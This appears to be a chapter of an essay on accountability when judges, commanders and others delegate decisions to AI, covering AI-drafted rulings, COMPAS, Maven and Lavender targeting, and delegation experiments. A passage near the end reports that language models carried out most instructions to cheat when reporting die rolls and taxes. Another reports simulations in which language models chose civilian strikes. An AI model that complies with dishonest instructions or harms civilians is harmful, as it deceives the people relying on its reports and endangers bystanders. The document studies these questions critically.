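American judges have employed law graduates as clerks since the 1880s, and clerks now write the first drafts of many opinions. In *Judicial Ghostwriting* (2011), Jeffrey Rosenthal and Albert Yoon measured how often Supreme Court justices used common words such as "the" and "of". Recent justices' styles varied more from one opinion to the next than their predecessors' had, which suggests that clerks were writing more of the opinions.

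Few people think a judge's opinion stops being hers because a clerk drafted it. In the usual defence of the practice, the judge has read the parties' arguments, often heard them in court, and told the clerk which side should win and why. She can ask the clerk about anything in the draft that puzzles her. The clerk also works for her alone, and may tell her that the opinion "won't write", meaning that the reasons don't support the result. Judges sometimes change their minds when this happens. So a judge can delegate the writing because she has already done much of the deciding, and because the clerk may object.

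Those conditions failed in the chambers of two federal judges in 2025. Neals (2025), a judge in New Jersey, told the courts' administrators in a letter that a law student working for him had used ChatGPT, against his instructions, to research a ruling in a securities case. Wingate (2025), a judge in Mississippi, wrote that his clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily stopped the state from enforcing its ban on diversity programmes in public schools. Both judges wrote that the court had published an early draft by mistake, before the normal review. In both cases the parties' lawyers, not the judges, pointed out the errors.

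Yet both judges had signed the rulings, as The Washington Times (2025) noted. Neither explained in his letter how he came to sign an unreviewed draft. The signatures matter more than the students' and clerks' use of AI, because a signed order binds people whether or not the judge has read it.

Judge Neals put into writing his ban on generative AI for research and drafting, and strengthened his review process. Judge Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft before he sees it, and his staff print every cited case and attach it to the final draft. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors would rather embrace the technology than ban it. Wingate's method has the advantage of catching errors from any source, including a tired clerk. Neither judge's changes ensure that he has thought about the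 case, although attaching the printed cases makes that easier.

Senator Charles Grassley, whose inquiries prompted the letters, argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. In practice, judges face fewer sanctions than lawyers. A federal judge normally holds office for life unless Congress removes him, and people generally cannot sue him over a ruling. He is held accountable mainly by having to give reasons that a higher court can review, so it matters a great deal whether those reasons are his own.

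### A risk score that judges may consider

Judges were using software's conclusions long before software could write opinions. In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges: trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and answers to questions. COMPAS rated Loomis a high risk on all three scales. The judge cited the scores among his reasons for refusing probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

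Loomis objected that he could not inspect COMPAS, the program that produced his score. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so he could correct the facts used in the score but could not challenge how COMPAS weighted them. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. It held that judges may consider such scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also warn judges about the scores' limits, including that COMPAS compares people with groups of past offenders and cannot identify which individuals will offend again.

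It is hard to enforce a rule that a score may inform a judge but not determine the result. The sentencing judge later said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. Nobody else can verify that, and the judge may not have known how much the scores influenced him. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the outcome, complained that the lawyers could tell the court very little about how COMPAS worked.

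Under *Loomis*, the judge at least had to come up with reasons himself, because a risk score comes without any. Software that drafts a whole ruling also drafts the reasons. A judge who followed it could publish what looks like independent reasoning and satisfy *Loomis* without having reasoned at all.

### What judges may hand over now

English judicial guidance puts the responsibility on the judge. *Seven key insights* (Lee, 2025) reports that Lord Justice Birss, who later gave the main judgment in *Mazur*, explained that judges take "full personal responsibility for what goes out in their name". Birss compared AI to a web search, which is useful for recalling something you once knew but unsafe for finding an answer you could not recognise as correct. The April 2025 version of the guidance also advised judges that public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". AI has improved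 a lot since then, but Birss's test depends on what the judge can recognise, not on how good the software is.

The US federal courts issued interim guidance on AI in July 2025. According to the Administrative Office of the US Courts (2025), which described the guidance to the Senate, judges should be wary of delegating core functions such as deciding cases, and should independently verify everything AI produces. The judges and staff who use AI, and those who approve its use, are accountable for the work. The description does not specify how much of the reasoning a judge must do before signing.

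In a 2025 decision about whether a taxpayer could obtain certain documents, the English tax tribunal judge Christopher McNall disclosed that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the papers and had checked the summaries. He had not used it for legal research, and he had weighed the arguments entirely himself. He thought the case suited this approach because it was a procedural dispute decided on paper, with no witnesses whose honesty he had to judge.

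Others have proposed going further in small cases. In 2023 Sir Geoffrey Vos, as head of civil justice in England and Wales, suggested that AI might eventually take some very minor decisions, if people knew that a machine had decided and could always appeal to a human judge. According to the New Law Journal's *Justice at the algorithm’s edge* (2026), the lawyer Ben Roe has since examined proposals for AI-assisted decisions in low-value claims, weighing them against the right to a fair trial and the symbolic authority of a human judge. Lee notes that Birss has said AI may one day decide some cases better than people can, although Birss thought that day was not close.

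A right of appeal protects only people who use it. Someone who has lost £200 may reasonably decide that an appeal isn't worth an afternoon, so many wrong decisions could stand unless officials also checked a random sample. Small claims can also raise difficult questions, as Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada over its chatbot did.

Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties agree to use, and some already let software draft their decisions. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched a service for construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. Software summarises each side's case, and the parties can correct the summary. The software then analyses the claims and drafts an award with reasons, which a human arbitrator reviews, edits if necessary and signs. Both sides must agree to use the service, which partly answers the objection that a machine is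 judging people who never accepted it.

The arbitrator's review matters a great deal because courts rarely reconsider whether an award is right, though they may annul one whose reasons are fictitious. Charlotin lists a Québec award that a court annulled in April 2026 because the arbitrator had relied on authorities that did not exist.

### When the draft is good and the judge agrees

Suppose a subcontractor claims £40,000 for extra work on a building but has none of the written orders the contract required for extras. Software drafts a correct, well-reasoned ruling against him. The judge reads it, agrees with every step and signs it. Is she properly taking responsibility for the ruling?

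Courts often treat agreement with reasons as enough to make them a judge's own. When three judges hear an appeal in England, one may write the judgment and the other two add only "I agree", yet all three are responsible for the result. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a judgment in which 321 of the 368 paragraphs came almost word for word from the winning side's submissions. It held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put his mind to the issues. The judge had rejected some of the winning side's claims, which suggested that he had considered the issues himself.

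This tolerance is reasonable because people can make an argument their own without inventing it, as a student does when she follows a proof and sees why each step holds. If the judge understands why the missing written order defeats the claim, that is her own reason for rejecting it. The subcontractor also gets an explanation he can test and challenge on appeal. He would gain little if she spent two days rewriting it in her own words.

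The best objection is that she may have agreed because the draft was fluent. The experiments on automation bias in medicine suggest that expertise is only a partial defence against this. If the software had drafted an equally polished ruling for the subcontractor, perhaps arguing that the builder had waived the requirement by approving extras by email, she might have signed that instead. If she would have, the draft decided the case and her agreement added nothing. AI also removes the warning a clerk gives when a result can't be justified in writing, because software can produce a plausible opinion for almost any result.

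She might also miss what the draft leaves out, because if she reads only the draft, she will never see the emails. The two appeal judges who say "I agree" have usually read the papers and heard the lawyers, so their agreement is based on more than their colleague's text. The US Supreme Court said in *Morgan* that whoever decides must consider the evidence.

These objections show that a judge must know the case well enough that she could have rejected the draft, not that she must write the reasons herself. If she has read the subcontractor's evidence and his best argument, and then finds the draft convincing, she seems to me to be in much the same position as a judge who relies on a good clerk. Someone who believes that being judged is like being forgiven would still want her to do the reasoning from the start, but would also have to object to a great many human judgments.

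The judges in *Ayinde* rejected a version of the defence that none of this matters if the ruling is right, saying it "entirely misses the point". Forey had argued that real cases supported the principles for which she had cited fake ones, and her side had compared the error to a mislabelled tin with the correct product inside.

In October 2026, two other High Court judges seemed more relaxed when they reviewed a Crown Prosecution Service decision to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that a senior prosecutor, Ravinder Dhillon, cited a nonexistent 2024 case three times in her written reasons, and that a more senior colleague confirmed the decision six days later. The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.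 Dhillon said she had meant a 2009 House of Lords decision. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but asked only whether the legal principles in her reasons were wrong. They found that the principles were not wrong and upheld the decision.

The two rulings are consistent, because one concerned a lawyer's conduct and the other whether a decision was lawful. But together they mean that an official's decision can stand even when she gives a bad account of her reasons. The boy learned that the law permitted his prosecution, but not how a case that never existed came to be among the reasons for it.

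Courts are stricter when a judge's own order cites false authority. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court vacated a trial judge's order and sent the case back after, according to Charlotin, both the prosecutor and the judge had relied on fabricated cases. The court also imposed a six-month suspension from appearing before it.

### Telling agreement from rubber-stamping

A signature doesn't show whether the judge spent a day or a minute on the draft, so courts would need other evidence. The easiest to collect is how often judges change the software's drafts. Only changes to the result or the reasons should count, since Amadigwe also amended the draft he was sent.

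As the software improves, amendment rates, like false citations, become less informative about how carefully people read its output. Suppose the software reaches the wrong result in 2% of cases, and a careful judge would catch four fifths of those errors. In 500 cases she should change about eight results, and she would have less than a one in a thousand chance of changing none. A judge who changed none was therefore almost certainly not reading carefully. But if the software is wrong only once in a thousand cases, even a careful judge has about a two in three chance of changing nothing in 500.

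A better test is whether the judge can defend the ruling without the draft in front of her. A week later, she should be able to state the subcontractor's best argument, explain why it failed and say what evidence would have changed the result. Lawyers face a similar test whenever a judge questions them in court. Wilson's story did not withstand such questioning, and neither did Forey's first account of where her cases came from. English judges sometimes face a similar test when they give judgment aloud at the end of a hearing.

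Judges would be harder to question afterwards. American courts have protected decision-makers from such questioning since the last of the *Morgan* cases, and a losing party could use the questioning to harass a judge or reopen every ruling. A court service could instead test judges privately during training, or pick a few rulings at random for a colleague to discuss with the judge who signed them. An arbitration service could require the same test of arbitrators who want to stay on its list.

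Researchers could also test the worry about persuasive drafts. They would give judges the same case file and randomly assign each judge a draft for the claimant, a draft for the defendant, or no draft, with both drafts as well written as the software can make them. If the three groups reached much the same results, that would be good evidence that reading a draft and agreeing with it is a real decision. If most judges signed whichever draft they received, the software's drafts would be determining the outcomes, even if the judges sincerely agreed with them.

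## Can a commander answer for targets a machine proposes?

A judge can usually take another day over a draft ruling, but a commander may have hundreds of proposed targets to consider in a day, or a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile. People who think that any task can be delegated can still point to the armed forces, where doctrine establishes who will answer before anything goes wrong. Under US Army Regulation 600-20, "commanders are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Under US Navy Regulations, a captain can delegate authority but remains responsible for the ship.

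Navies hold captains strictly accountable for their ships. A captain can expect to lose her command if her ship runs aground while she is asleep, even if the officer on watch made the mistake. This accountability comes with the rank and needs little proof of fault, so it would work much the same way if software had been steering. But criminal law requires more than rank to convict a commander of war crimes.

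### Command responsibility

The modern law of command responsibility began with the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines at the end of the Second World War. His troops killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. Yamashita said he had neither ordered the killings nor known about them, and that American attacks had cut him off from his men. A US military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the US Army hanged him in February 1946.

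Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that nobody had accused Yamashita of taking part in the crimes or even of knowing about them. He argued that American forces had done all they could to break up Yamashita's communications and were now condemning him for losing control. A commander who cannot keep up with a fast targeting system might make a similar complaint, but her difficulty would come from a system her own side chose rather than from enemy action.

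Later law moved some way towards Murphy. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires prosecutors to prove four things about a military commander:

- Forces under her effective control committed a crime that the court can try.
- She knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to.
- She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation and prosecution.
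- The crime resulted from her failure to control the forces properly.

Effective control means a practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, so a formal position of command is not enough. In 2016 the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, over murders, rapes and pillaging by his militia in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was for him to investigate troops in another country. These requirements of control and knowledge are close to the control view, unlike military doctrine, which is close to the permissive view.

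A machine doesn't meet the first requirement, because software has no intentions and cannot commit a crime. If a program lists a school as a barracks and every officer who sees the list honestly believes it, perhaps nobody has committed a war crime, in which case there was none for the commander to prevent. She also cannot punish the program or send it for trial, although she can withdraw it or have it repaired. A court could try to treat the program as a subordinate, but Article 22 requires judges to read definitions of crimes strictly and not to extend them by analogy.

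The commander can still commit a crime, for example by ordering an attack on a building that she knows is a school. Carelessness is harder to prosecute, because the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. A commander who approves a long list of targets without reading it may therefore have done something seriously wrong that the International Criminal Court cannot punish.

Other rules bind a commander even when nobody has committed a crime. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, to choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible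 precautions. These duties are the same whether a sergeant or a program proposed the target.

A state is also responsible for what its armed forces do, and owes reparation for violations even if no court can convict anyone. People who want to move accountability from individuals to organisations can cite this rule as an old precedent.

### From finding a target to striking it

"Targeting" covers several competencies, and armed forces delegated many of them long before AI.

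| Stage | Work that staff or machines already do | What a commander of a set rank usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Drones and satellites collect images, and software picks out vehicles and buildings | Deciding what to look for |
| Identifying | Analysts and software combine sources and nominate targets | Setting how much evidence a nomination needs |
| Estimating civilian harm | Staff use software to model the blast and the people nearby | Setting the level of expected harm that requires higher approval |
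| Approving | Lawyers and intelligence officers advise | The decision, at a rank that rises with the expected harm |
| Striking | Crews fire, and guidance systems steer the weapon | Permission to fire, including any use of automatic modes |

The current debate centres on the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir builds for the US military. It combines satellite images, intelligence reports and other data. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Maven thus contributes to most of the stages before approval.

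Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one kind of military AI may not apply to another. Sparrow's 2007 argument concerned an aircraft that chooses its own targets, while Maven supports people who choose them. With Maven, the person who approved a strike can be asked why, but the worry is that her only reason may be that the target was on the list.

Requiring a senior person's approval does not guarantee much scrutiny. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed the approval of Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. In July 2003, The New York Times reported that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all. Commanders may have proposed only strikes they could justify, so this doesn't prove that he approved them without scrutiny. The rule did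 make it clear who had to answer for those deaths, which is an advantage even if he never refused a strike.

### Minutes to decide

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport used by both civilian and military planes. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was a fighter descending towards the ship. He fired about seven minutes after takeoff, killing all 290 people on board.

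The navy's investigation concluded that the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected. The navy disciplined nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his service as captain. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

In 2003, Patriot air defence batteries in Iraq made the opposite mistake. On 23 March the software in one battery classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile. The aircraft's identification signal had apparently failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot strike killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, found in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

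The Vincennes crew misread accurate data, while the Patriot crew believed a false classification. A rule that a person must make the final decision would have prevented neither disaster, since a person did make it. Rogers and the Patriot crew could truthfully say they believed they were under attack and had almost no time. That is a real answer, but most of what went wrong happened earlier, when other people, who had months to think, decided how to display the data, train the crews and set the conditions for firing.

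### Lavender and the time for each review

Israel's use of AI in Gaza raised the problem of volume as well as speed. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that the army had used a program called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said the army had approved the wide use of Lavender's lists early in the war, after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. According to the sources, that was often only long enough to confirm that the target was a man.

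The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. This denial only partly contradicts the reporting, because officers can be required to examine each target independently and still spend only 20 seconds on it. Records of how long the reviews took would be better evidence than either account.

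If the reported figures are right, a list of 37,000 names with one error in ten contains about 3,700 people whom the army wrongly marked. Checking that each target is male would remove few of them besides the women. Checking a sample can establish that the list is 90% accurate, but an army that acts on that figure has decided to accept that 10% of the people on the list are there by mistake. The officers who made that decision can answer for it, much as a manufacturer answers for a known failure rate, but they need a far better reason than the manufacturer does.

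How long a reviewer can spend on each nomination depends on simple arithmetic:

*minutes per nomination* = *number of reviewers* × *minutes each can spend* ÷ *number of nominations*

Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said in 2023 that another of its systems produced 100 targets a day. Ten analysts with six hours each to review targets could spend 36 minutes on each one. If one general also had to approve all 100 and could spare 90 minutes, she would have 54 seconds for each. Requiring approval from a higher rank leaves fewer people to share the work.

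American plans involve far more volume. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps uses Maven, describes a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. The corps estimated that about 20 people could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people split the 1,000 decisions evenly, they would have 72 seconds for each. This rate was a goal, and many of the decisions would be to reject a target, but 72 seconds is still less than the ninety that the hospital in the earlier example gave its doctor for a letter.

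At the 20 seconds per target in Abraham's report, an officer who reviews 60 targets a day spends 20 minutes on them. An eight-hour day would allow eight minutes for each. Unless other duties filled the rest of his day, the number of targets does not excuse such short reviews. His superiors could have required more care without reducing the number he reviewed.

### The school at Minab

The best-documented case of 2026 is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. Other counts are higher, and the International Commission of Jurists (2026) put the number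 at 175 or more.

The school had once stood inside a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2016 a wall separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times, and the school later had its own website. American databases still listed the site as a military facility. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports, based on Bloomberg's interviews with officials who knew of the Pentagon's inquiry, that some intelligence analysts had noticed the changes but the main targeting database did not include them.

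Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes, they also said that the system had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their role.

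In March, officials had told The New York Times (2026) that the cause was probably ordinary human error and unlikely to be new technology. The two accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the record, Maven passed the mistake on, and the people who received its list had little time to question it. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but what that person knew matters more.

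More time would have helped the reviewer only if she had used it to check a source other than Maven and the military database, which agreed with each other. A recent satellite image or an internet search might have revealed the school in minutes. Since someone could have known about the school, the analysts who saw the changes, the managers of the database, the officials who cut the civilian-harm staff and the commander who approved the target may all bear some responsibility.

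It is less clear whether any of them committed a crime. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming the crime of making a civilian object the target of an attack, while Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes a finding of indiscriminate attacks, covering Minab and a second strike. An officer who honestly believed that the school was a military building would have a defence to a charge of intentionally attacking a civilian building. The duty to take precautions does not depend on her belief in the same way, and Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the United States appeared not to have taken all feasible precautions.

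In March, the military's internal investigation reached a preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the strike (The Intercept, *Pentagon Report*, 2026). The Pentagon then gave the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command. According to KEYT, members of Congress said that the general had submitted a first version in April and that Central Command had held it since. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had not announced a release date.

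Accountability has so far failed the first of Kun's three tests, because Congress asked for information and did not get it. AI had little to do with that failure. Under the rule that a commander answers for everything her command does, people know whom to ask, but her superiors can still prevent her from replying.

Central Command has changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the military and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff must also refresh planned targets more thoroughly before a strike. Maven still cannot correct the military's main database, so the error behind the Minab strike could recur if people ignore Maven's warnings.

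### Could machines reduce civilian harm?

These changes reflect the best argument for using AI in targeting, which is that software could catch mistakes as well as repeat them. A program can compare every target with new satellite images each night, which no staff could do by hand. It doesn't get frightened or want revenge. It could also record which officer opened each file and for how long, which would make it much easier to tell whether the officer had reviewed the target or approved it without checking. Investigators knew from the ship's computer records that Flight 655 had been climbing.

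The public evidence on whether AI reduces civilian harm is poor. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions for imaginary states. All three models sometimes attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The models also accepted more civilian harm as a crisis went on. But they were general-purpose models that are now well out of date, and Drinkall compared them only with one another, so the results do not establish that human officers would do better. They are still a good reason to test a model before using it.

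A careful officer can still get it wrong. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, former US Army Ranger Ray Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a battle. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

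Ramos thinks AI might have helped that day by flagging contradictions in what he was hearing. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open sea or sky. But he argues that in close combat on the ground a machine should inform the decision and never make it, because AI calculates probabilities and cannot judge whether a child by the road is playing or planting a bomb. His argument is partly a prediction about what AI can do, and similar predictions have turned out wrong in other fields. His own case also shows that a well-trained person can misjudge a scene.

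His conduct afterwards supports his conclusion better. Ramos could tell the wounded men what he had heard, why he had believed it and that he had given the order. If a machine had fired, somebody could still have accepted responsibility for deploying it, but nobody could have explained the decision to fire as the person who made it. People who value such an explanation will want a human to decide even if machines make somewhat fewer mistakes. But it is harder to ask civilians to accept extra deaths for the sake of a better explanation.

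In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, Schwarz (2026) objects that work on "responsible AI" in the military is mostly about whether a system complies with the law, which is not the same as whether it is ethical. The word "responsibility" comes from the Latin for pledging something in return. Schwarz takes it to mean answering to other people, including those a strike will harm, and regarding them as human beings instead of data points.

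This argument is close to the one about dignity and faces the same objection, that artillery crews also fire at coordinates. But Schwarz identifies a duty that military accountability usually leaves out, which is to answer to the people harmed. A commander answers to her superiors and perhaps to a court or a legislature. The parents in Minab have the strongest claim to an explanation, but no military rule lets them demand one from her.

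### The rules on military AI

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack, and what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances. Senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Because the directive is about weapons, it gives little guidance on how long an officer should spend on a list of proposed targets from a program like Maven.

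Australian defence policy relies on an "Accountable Officer", a role that Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) discuss together with the chain of command in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They argue more generally that technical records can show that an AI agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave that permission. Deciding in advance who will answer for the system solves that problem, as an engineer's seal does. It also has the same weakness, because it is fair to the officer only if she has enough control over the system.

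Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on conventional weapons. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, but its resolutions are not binding. Many governments want to ban autonomous weapons that people cannot control and regulate the rest, while several major military powers prefer to rely on existing law.

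States have gone furthest in promising human control over nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of all actions critical to decisions about using them. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is an easier promise than one about conventional targets, because leaders hope never to make the decision and have no daily list of targets to work through. Yet a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of incoming missiles, and the pledge does not prevent software from producing that warning.

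## Do people who delegate behave worse or escape blame?

Military doctrine and the rules for solicitors and doctors keep responsibility with the person who delegates. These rules restrain her only if she expects to answer for the result and others do hold her responsible. Machiavelli advised princes to let others carry out unpopular measures, evidently expecting people to blame them instead of the prince.

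### Handing an unfair choice to someone else

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this advice on students in Zurich. Each group of four had 20 points to share, with each point worth three Swiss francs. The student in charge could give everyone 5 points, or could give 9 each to herself and a second student and 1 each to the other two. In one version she could also pass the choice to the second student, who gained just as much from the unfair split as she did. One of the two remaining students could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

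In another version, the student in charge could let a die choose. Everyone knew it had a 40% chance of picking the unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the student in charge | Points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| She chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| She let the second student choose | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| She let the die choose | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person thus spared her about 70% of the punishment. The students seem to have expected this, since only 17% of those in charge delegated when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also earned the most, 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When other students played the game ten times in changing groups, the recipients never learned to punish delegators more, and delegation became more common.

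But delegation did not lead to more unfair splits when the recipients could punish. About 39% of groups ended up with the unfair split when the student in charge could delegate and 38% when she couldn't, because most of the second students chose fairly. This comparison is rough, since each version had only about 35 groups.

Recipients fared worse when people could pick their delegates. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) compared people who repeatedly divided money with a recipient themselves with people who hired agents to do it. The agents gave recipients significantly less and often almost nothing. People tended to hire the agents who gave away the least, so they could get a selfish result without asking for one. According to Bartling and Fischbacher, the usual explanation is that the employer feels less responsible while the agent feels he is only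 carrying out orders.

The die is a better stand-in for software than the second student, because nobody can hold a die accountable. In that version, the student in charge received 4.64 points of punishment when she chose the unfair split herself, and leaving the choice to the die reduced this by only about a third. This is mildly encouraging for the permissive view, since most of the blame stayed with the delegator when nobody else could take it.

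### Cheating through a machine

Someone who delegates to software can often state a goal without saying how to reach it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how people use that freedom. They paid 597 Americans to report ten die rolls each, at one cent per point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, worth 35 cents, so a person who reported ten sixes gained 25 cents by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the rest had to leave the reporting to a simple program.

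| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| By giving the program a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the program | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

In a second study, people could either use the program they were offered or report the rolls themselves. About half delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

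Participants who cheated by writing rules had to tell the program to report, say, a six whenever they rolled a one. Those who turned a dial towards profit could get the same effect without stating the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make people more willing to cheat because they let people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, or looking dishonest to others. A manager who tells debt-collection software to maximise recoveries is giving a similarly vague instruction. Vagueness does not fully explain the cheating, though, because a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write out the rules, which the researchers had not expected.

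The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have had about a 14% chance of counting as honest. But the main results held when the researchers compared the sizes of the reported numbers instead, and when they relabelled the dial.

People also wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they would for a chatbot. About a quarter of them asked for some cheating. In the die-roll task, people asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked other people to. In a similar task about declaring income for tax, they asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from people.

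The bigger difference was in how often agents obeyed. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Language models carried out about 60% of them in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, a paralegal who won't file a false statement protects the court as well as herself, and replacing her with software removes that protection unless the software also refuses.

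Delegating to machines does not always make people more selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation increased cooperation in a game where all players risk losing their money unless the group contributes enough. Selfish players in that game also endanger their own money, whereas people who cheated in the die-roll task could only gain.

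### When the machine makes the mistake

In 2017 Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when fares rose after a rival went bankrupt. The head of Germany's cartel office replied that companies "can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can escape blame by delegating to a machine.

The 149 participants each solved ten logic puzzles, then decided whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine if a stranger received a bonus. The delegate was another participant for some and, for others, a program that made as many mistakes as the participants did. The stranger could raise or cut the participant's pay by up to four euros, depending on the participant's decision and its outcome.

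When the delegate succeeded, strangers rewarded delegators about as well as people who had relied on their own answers. When the delegate failed, delegators fared significantly better if the delegate was a program rather than a person. Participants don't seem to have expected this, because they were no more willing to delegate to the program than to a person.

This seems to conflict with the Zurich experiment, where delegating to a die protected the delegator less than delegating to a person did. But the student who used a die stood to profit from the unfair split, and a student who delegated to a person gave the recipients someone else to punish. In the puzzle experiment, the delegator gained nothing from the mistake and was the only one strangers could penalise. People may more readily excuse someone who relied in good faith on a machine that failed than someone who used a machine to take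 their money.

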